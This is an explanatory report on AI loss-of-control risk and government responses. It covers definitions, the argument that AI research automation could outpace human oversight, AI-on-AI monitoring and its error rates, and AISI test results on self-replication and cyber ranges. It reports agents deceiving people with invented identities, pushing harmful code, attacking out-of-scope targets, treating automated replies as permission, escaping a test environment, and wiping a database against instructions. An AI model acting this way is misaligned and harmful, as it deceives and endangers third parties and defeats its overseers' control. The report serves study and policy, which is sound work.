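# How governments outside the United States have responded to the risk of losing control over advanced AI

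## What loss of control means and who has warned governments about it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether temporarily or permanently. The concern is mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, scientists, state institutes and employees of AI companies have warned governments that this could happen, and lately that it may happen soon. Apart from China, few countries outside the United States have a leading AI developer on their territory, so most of their governments are being warned about a technology they neither build nor supervise.

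An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at what it has done. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. It can arise because developers train a model by rewarding results rather than specifying its aims directly, and the model may learn to earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. A misaligned model is still under control if its developer notices the fault and can retrain it or switch it off.

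### Misuse, malfunction and dependence

In a case of misuse, a person directs an AI system to do something harmful and the system does it. Britain had a probable example in November 2026, when a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Investigators had not yet established who was behind it, but on Burnham's account the attackers controlled the tools they used, which would make the attack misuse rather than loss of control.

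An ordinary malfunction differs from a loss of control in that people can still step in and put it right. If a benefits chatbot quotes last year's rates, for example, somebody can correct the data. The distinction does not depend on what caused the failure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for policymakers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that a "pure malfunction", with no misalignment behind it, could also start a loss of control if the system already had enough access and resources.

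Gradual dependence is harder to separate. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system sort applications, then draft the decisions, and then lets go the staff who knew how to do the work. The ministry can still switch the system off, but it is unlikely to, because it no longer has staff who can take over. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seems to have meant something like this when he wrote in a November 2026 post, reported by Common Dreams, that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is too uncertain for their method. This is a real gap, since a slow handover would give emergency planners no obvious moment to act.

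### Degrees of loss of control

Experts disagree on how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. In their playbook, Stix and colleagues compare two definitions that both came out of wide consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". The playbook cites a case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's, because the people in charge easily regained control.

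The playbook's answer is a scale with three degrees:

- **Deviation**: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control**: an event that causes great damage or suffering, and that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: an event of the greatest possible severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

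Two criteria, severity and persistence, divide them. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from doing anything further and halting the process it has already set off. The second part matters because switching off a model that had helped to release a pathogen would not stop the infection.

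Stix and colleagues use money as a stand-in for both criteria when placing events on the scale. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment, in which officials treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. The upper border is existential catastrophe, the point at which humanity loses all control over its own future.

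They then looked for loss-of-control scenarios to plot and found 40 in 130 works, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The least costly comes to $30 billion, so none of the 12 falls in the lowest class, where the database case belongs.

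The scale provides useful vocabulary but is a rather weak measure. The scenarios contain so little information about persistence that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both axes, so in practice the two criteria become one. An agent that did little damage but that nobody could remove from the internet would have no proper place on the graph, although a government would very much want to know about it. The $1.4 billion threshold is also American, and a smaller country could face a national emergency at a fraction of that amount. Stix and colleagues say that none of the borders is exact and invite others to find better measures.

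RAND, an American non-profit research institute, uses a single definition that doesn't distinguish degrees of loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Like the European definition, this one leaves open whether people can regain control, but it includes the consequences as well as the lost ability. The wiped database would probably fall outside it. Somani and colleagues also urged governments and developers to agree on a clear, shared definition.

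Seven months later, a British member of Parliament raised almost exactly that point with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asking how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no definition in his written answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), and did not address whether other departments shared one. He wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously, that the AI Security Institute (AISI, the state body that tests frontier models and advises the government) was studying it, and that a funding consortium was distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

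Officials may still have a working definition despite the omission. Stix and colleagues include a 2023 publication by the same department among the works whose definitions they compare. But a reader of the answer cannot tell when the British government would consider control lost, or whether the technology ministry and the security departments would agree. This is a problem because any duty to report an incident, and any plan for responding to one, needs a trigger.

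### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

Two public appeals opened the debate in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not describe how AI might cause extinction, so it warned about loss of control only by implication.

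After the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a group of governments sponsored a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by an international group of scientists, described loss of control in nearly the same words. Ministers could now cite sources that did not come from a company.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed it included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They believed that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. In the full form of that process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI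 systems helps build a more capable one with little or no human involvement. The signatories saw a real risk that progress would then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The letter's signatories wanted the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have that option. They reasoned that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Their request was more modest than the plea to slow AI down that Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Other governments appear in the letter only as partners in an effort that Washington would support. One signatory at Anthropic, commenting as a foreign national, called such support "existential".

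On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social platform X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Fortune's headline suggests that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* makes clear that he had worked there for four months and that the three years covered both companies. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that a tighter race would lead to corner-cutting. His resignation is therefore more useful as evidence of what someone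 who trained frontier models expects to happen next than as evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, for which it is weak.

The warning reached the British Parliament within a day. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, responded to Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons that same Wednesday. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence.

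Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of two essays. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He conceded that the incident did minimal economic damage, which would make it a deviation on Apollo's scale. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that democracies then seek an agreement with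 authoritarian states.

Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the day the British government released a warning letter from its own AI Security Institute (2026). He rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. One of his five principles is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could build its successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic had set itself an experimental wait of 14 days and delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

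### Warnings from people who sell the technology

Many of these people build and sell the systems they warn about. Sceptics suspect that they talk of danger to advertise how powerful their systems are. The timing of the second essay does little to reassure them, since it appeared eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

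Commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of the remedies AI companies propose. A company with billions in the bank can afford audits and licences that would bankrupt a small rival, and it will prefer rules that leave it in business. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made a related complaint about Wang's warning, in which Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked a government to make it do so. Fithian wanted democratic governments, rather than the industry, to set the agenda.

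The interest is much weaker evidence about whether the diagnosis is true. Companies also have reasons to play down the danger, since it can frighten customers and attract regulators, and their staff see models months before anyone else does. Not everyone who warns stands to gain, either. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. He did keep shares in OpenAI, and when a Stanford professor pressed him about them, he answered "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Zvi's newsletter of 19 November, *AI #195*, lists a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity. It is sensible for governments to treat what companies say as a lead to follow up, and to give more weight to tests and incident records that outsiders have checked.

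Governments' statements need similar care. Burnham told lawmakers in November 2026 that the world was at a "tipping point", less than nine months after Britain's technology ministry had passed over a request to define the risk. Neither fact shows whether any British official could order a company to withdraw a model, or who would handle an emergency call at night if an AI agent escaped human control. A speech is easy to make, and the position it states can change within a week. An official document shows what a ministry has decided, though it may bind nobody outside the ministry. Laws create duties only for the developers they cover, and only where an authority enforces them. An emergency plan may exist without any law behind it, and an agreement between states depends on the conduct of the other signatories. A government may do well on one of these and have almost nothing on another, and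 a single overall mark would hide that difference.

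## The argument that AI could outrun human oversight, and what experts expect

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 explaining why the institute thinks AI could get ahead of the people supervising it. The next day he asked them to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter draws on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports.

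Their argument runs in five steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems.
2. This may speed up progress.
3. People's capacity to check the work does not grow as fast as the work.
4. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.
5. Nobody has shown that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell conclude that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". However, they "remain highly uncertain", in words that the prime minister read to a parliamentary committee and The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They think progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, but they do not claim to know when it will or by how much.

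The claim that AI could outrun human oversight is fairly modest. A one-in-ten chance would make it true, and a government would still want to know about a risk of that size. The argument also holds without full recursive self-improvement. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than anyone can check, a company has an oversight problem even while people choose every project.

### How much of the research AI already does

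According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI reports the steepest change. At the start of 2026, each of its researchers directed an average of about half a working day of agent work per day. According to the letter, that has risen roughly twelvefold, to nearly six eight-hour days. Inc. Russia and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on an unsigned German blog, both give these numbers. The blog adds that agents complete almost half of the multi-hour research tasks without human help, and that on the rest they either need a person to step in or fail.

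Inc. Russia also reports that in September the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, came to about twice what the company paid its researchers. This probably overstates the shift, because running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than its list prices, and the pay figure leaves out shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's income.

Anthropic found that its model Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research. Anthropic had not yet seen any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

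Google has given no comparable number, but its account is similar. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, told the Financial Times that models increasingly help to build their successors and that this explains the recent jump in what Google's models can do. He said that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). OpenAI has for the first time placed a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its own "High" category for AI self-improvement.

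All of this evidence comes from the companies, and the measures are rough. Anthropic noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. OpenAI's figure measures the volume of agent work, not its value, and an agent can spend many hours on an experiment that produces nothing useful. Even so, three competitors describe the same trend, and the rises at OpenAI and Anthropic are too large for measurement error to explain easily. The first step of the argument seems right about the direction of the trend, though I would not rely on the exact percentages.

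### Whether progress has sped up

The letter's evidence on speed comes from METR, an independent testing organisation that worked with internal Anthropic data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report of 5 November, which found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

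In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. Both findings can be true, because an increase of 1.3 or 1.5 times is within METR's range but is not a doubling. ai-monitor's paraphrase, that AI models in general now improve about twice as fast, goes beyond METR's estimate, which covers only one company.

It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes probably "a majority" of it to AI. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, reports "almost all", and adds that this judgement relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders therefore can't determine which estimate is right. The difference matters a good deal because acceleration that comes from AI could produce further acceleration, whereas acceleration from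 buying more chips ends when the money runs out.

Linch argues that a doubling of overall progress understates what AI is doing. Progress depends on computing power, data and research, and AI directly speeds up only the research. If, for example, research accounts for half of progress and chips and data for the other half, research would have to go three times as fast for the total to double.

The same reasoning also gives grounds for doubt, because faster research yields less and less if chips and data do not keep up. According to Inc. Russia, De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledge three things that could slow progress: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

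In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine when the feedback loop would keep accelerating. Much depends on the returns to software research, meaning whether the quality of AI software doubles more than once or less than once when the total research ever done doubles. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. It assumes that AI does all the research, that better software makes it proportionally more productive, and that the supply of chips stays fixed.

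- **Returns of 1.5.** Doubling the total research makes the AI researchers about 2.8 times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so they finish it in about 71% of the time. Each round is shorter than the last, and progress keeps accelerating.
- **Returns of 0.5.** The AI researchers become only about 1.4 times as productive. The next doubling takes about 141% of the time, and progress slows even though no human is holding it back.

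Eth and Davidson also consider whether research could be held back by a need for ever more computing power to discover better methods, or by the time it takes to train a new model. If training takes half of a project's time, even instantaneous research in the other half would only double the pace.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That evidence comes from the past year, when companies were also spending enormous sums on chips. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. The second step of the argument therefore has reasonable support for one company over one year, but much weaker support as a forecast. However, the argument can hold even if the speed-up is modest, because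 if checking barely improves, research that goes 1.3 times as fast will still outpace it.

### Why human checking falls behind

Suppose one person can check four hours of AI agents' work a day. At the start of 2026, a researcher at OpenAI directed about half a working day of agent work each day, so one person could have checked all of it. When a researcher directs six eight-hour days of agent work each day, or 48 hours, one person can check about 8% of it.

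Checking 8% can still be useful. If an agent makes the same mistake every day and the checker picks hours at random, the chance of catching it at least once in 30 days is about 93%, assuming the checker recognises the mistake on sight. If the agent does something harmful only once, the chance is 8%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch repeated mistakes but to miss a single decisive act, which the more serious loss-of-control scenarios tend to involve.

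Companies try to improve on random checks by using software to pick out suspicious cases. ai-monitor cites the letter's figures for Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents work at once on an internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

The ratio is hard to interpret. Most of the flags may have been false alarms that a second automated filter could safely dismiss, and a safety team may learn more from 50 well-chosen transcripts than from 5,000 random ones. But the ratio does show that people at Anthropic supervise a monitoring system rather than reading what these agents do, so their control is only as good as that system. Kavukcuoglu's promise to keep human oversight at Google is similarly hard to assess, because he could keep it while people read only one flagged transcript in 2,000.

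People outside the companies see even less. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments and independent researchers may learn late what the models can do. Developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot verify that they keep to their own limits. AISI said it would propose voluntary standards on these points within weeks.

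### What happens when AI checks AI

AI monitors can read all 100,000 transcripts without getting tired, and a company can run more of them whenever it runs more agents. If they worked well, the gap between the amount of work and the number of people would matter much less, and this step of the argument would be much weaker.

AI monitors make mistakes, and those mistakes may not be independent. ai-monitor reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations when it monitored another model. If two monitors each miss 19% and their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation only about 4% of the time. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and misses the same violations, the pair still misses 19%. Models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so a pair of them would probably miss somewhere between 4% and 19%.

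Errors can also carry over from one generation of models to the next. A research agent might introduce a flaw into the training data for a new model, and a monitor might miss it. The flawed model would then help build and check its successor. AISI's primer points out that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A human researcher who reads only a small sample would have to find a flaw that several models had already missed.

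Ordinary bugs and misjudgements would be enough to weaken oversight, even if no AI system deceived anyone. Deception would make matters worse, because a model could exploit any weaknesses it detected in its monitor. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published a report on how today's oversight methods could degrade as models become more capable.

### Safety techniques and the missing premise

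De Zoete and Burnikell write that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail, and in one sense it is unavoidable, since nobody can test a technique on a system that does not exist yet.

The speed of progress makes this a practical worry. If each generation of models is only slightly better than the last and arrives a year later, developers can test their safeguards on it and fix the weak points before the next one. They have less time if the improvements get larger or come sooner. AISI warns in its primer that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. The fifth step of the argument therefore depends heavily on the second.

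Agents that speed up AI research can surely speed up safety research too, to some extent. But a model's capability is easier to score than its trustworthiness. An agent can try thousands of changes to see which one raises the share of programming problems that a model solves, for example. The inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results, cited in the letter as a reason progress might slow, would probably hold back safety research more than capability research.

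To show that poor oversight would lead to a harmful loss of control, the argument also needs the premise that some of the unchecked systems will be misaligned or will fail in some other serious way. Poor oversight does no harm if the AI system happens to do what its developers want. The premise needs its own evidence, from tests and from real incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant to both oversight and misalignment, because OpenAI's agents carried it out and OpenAI learned what they had done only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

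### Why experts disagree about what comes next

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate its own development. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They split into two camps, one expecting rapid progress leading to superintelligence and the other expecting slower progress and then a plateau. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes both camps and the assumptions behind their views.

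The workshop's participants also doubted that evidence could show in advance which camp is right. In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 considers this the report's most important finding and concludes that the debate may not end in time for governments to act on the answer.

The fast and slow camps can accept every number in the letter and still interpret OpenAI's figures differently. Those figures show agents completing almost half of the multi-hour research tasks alone. The fast camp expects agents to complete nearly all the tasks soon, while the slow camp suspects that the remaining half contains the hard part, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

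The workshop took place before most of those numbers existed, and progress in 2026 has been closer to what the fast camp predicted. This does not refute the slow camp, which mainly claims that progress will plateau later, since a year of quick progress would be expected before either a plateau or a runaway. A government that waits for the experts to agree is in effect betting that the slow camp is right, because it will have time to prepare afterwards only if progress is slow.

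### A survey of 272 experts

According to TechTarget, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland's School of Psychology asked a broader group, 272 AI experts in 37 countries, to assess 24 categories of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds.

The experts estimated how likely each of 24 categories of risk was to have a catastrophic outcome, meaning more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society. They put the chance above 10% for 18 categories if current trends continue. In a scenario with better safeguards, five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

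Loss of control is not one of those five by name, though it overlaps with dangerous capabilities. Most of the experts' leading concerns were about what people do with AI, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and the concentration of power. The experts also worried that competitive pressure leads companies to deploy unsafe systems. This concern bears more directly on the letter's argument, because a company in a race has less time to check its agents' work.

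The survey's 10% figure uses a far lower threshold than Hubinger's estimate, which was also above 10% but concerned human extinction. In the survey, a cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the same attack would be a bounded loss of control at most, and only if an AI system out of human control had caused it. The survey results therefore can't serve as an estimate of the risk of extinction or of permanent loss of control.

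Surveys like this are good evidence of what informed people believe. This one shows that serious concern extends well beyond the staff of a few American companies, which weakens the suspicion that the industry invented the danger to promote its products. It is much weaker evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because nobody has a track record of predicting one, and people who agree to take part in a long study of AI risk may be more worried than those who decline. Participants in a Delphi study also see each other's answers, so their views may converge either because they have learned something or because they would rather not stand out.

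The experts agreed more readily on who should act. They gave developers, regulators and standards bodies the main responsibility for reducing the risks, and thought the general public would suffer most if those groups failed. Governments of countries without a leading AI developer can act directly only through regulators and standards.

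## What government tests of AI models have found

Whether people could lose control of an AI model depends on what the model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can copy itself onto other computers but never tries to is less worrying than one that tries whenever a task gets difficult. Government testers have to measure both ability and tendency, which require different kinds of tests.

Some tests measure what a model can do. Testers ask it outright to do something and give it every advantage, which may mean removing the safeguards that make the public version refuse, adding software tools and letting it work for hours. The resulting score is a minimum, since a better set-up might get more out of the model. Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Testers give it an ordinary goal, leave open a forbidden way of reaching it, and count how often the model uses it. The result is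 a rate for one scenario, and a small change in the instructions can alter it.

Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 systems. The institute uses automatically marked questions, long written tasks such as laboratory protocols, attacks by human experts on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people complete a task. The tests most relevant to loss of control have the model work as an agent. The institute usually runs each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

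On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. These scores may be too low, because AISI later found that allowing agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

### Self-replication

If an AI model could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's reach, switching it off would mean finding every copy. AISI measures the skills a model would need to copy itself with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench, and has tracked 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

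The tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting computing power, installing a copy of the model on it, and keeping access to that computing power. In one task, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require. The tests take place in controlled environments, and the tasks are simpler than their real counterparts.

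A score of 60% is an average over separate tasks, so it does not mean that a model would replicate in six out of ten attempts. Real replication requires a model to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. If its chances were 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but it would get through all four only about 7% of the time. The second case is closer to what AISI found. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

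AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate unprompted. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it is more than a year out of date. The rise from 5% to 60% is probably the more useful finding, because it shows how quickly models can gain the skills they lack.

### Attacks on simulated networks

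AISI also tests whether models can break into cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The testers tell the models to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would do so on its own initiative. The results matter for loss of control because an agent that can break into a well-protected network may also be able to get around restrictions people have placed on it.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, requires an attack of 32 steps. AISI described it as a "small, weakly defended network", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from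 about 3% to 56%. The test therefore showed that GPT-5.5 could complete such an attack, but did not show how reliably it could do so or how likely it was to succeed against a well-defended network. In its cyber tests at the time, AISI normally switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous use.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control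 of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five-hour figure in Engadget's headline is for the fastest run.

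The test had several features that favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to the attack. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.
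- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations have.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of the models' skill, since bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could all improve the results. But the danger to a real company could be lower than the findings suggest, because the company may have people watching its network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

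For a government, the failed prediction may matter as much as the result. AISI's staff see frontier models earlier than almost anyone outside the companies, and they expected the range to go unsolved for much longer, but a model solved it the first time they used it. The institute has so far announced results only for OpenAI's models and plans to test other companies' models.

### The 122 runs in July 2026

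In July 2026 AISI accidentally obtained evidence about how models tend to behave. While comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, it ran the new range's challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The worst of these actions came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept code it had written to do harm. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also messaged other real people, trying to get them to run harmful code. Another agent publicly offered to work with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security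 team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Since the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent trials, since some agents picked up what others had left.

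The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates the test from the institute's other systems.

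The runs therefore can't show whether, or how often, a publicly available model would do such things. They do show that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of an assigned goal even when nobody has asked it to. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", which seems accurate.

The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It found the activity afterwards through general security monitoring, because it was not monitoring the evaluation in real time. The incident would be at most a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, because people easily stopped the agents. Still, expert staff who had set out to study dangerous behaviour took three days to notice the activity. AISI now requires a specific reason for any internet access in its tests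 and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

### GPT-6 Astra and out-of-scope targets

AISI looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, this time in a simulation that touched no live systems. AISI again switched off the classifiers. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task, getting malicious code into software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

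The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't fully explain the behavior.

Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is surely better than not asking, but it protects nobody if no person reads the request, and a company with thousands of agents will be tempted to automate its replies too.

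The 29.2% figure reflects skill as well as inclination, because it counts only completed attacks. Some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore come from GPT-6 Astra being better at hacking. Skill can't explain the whole gap, though, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models.

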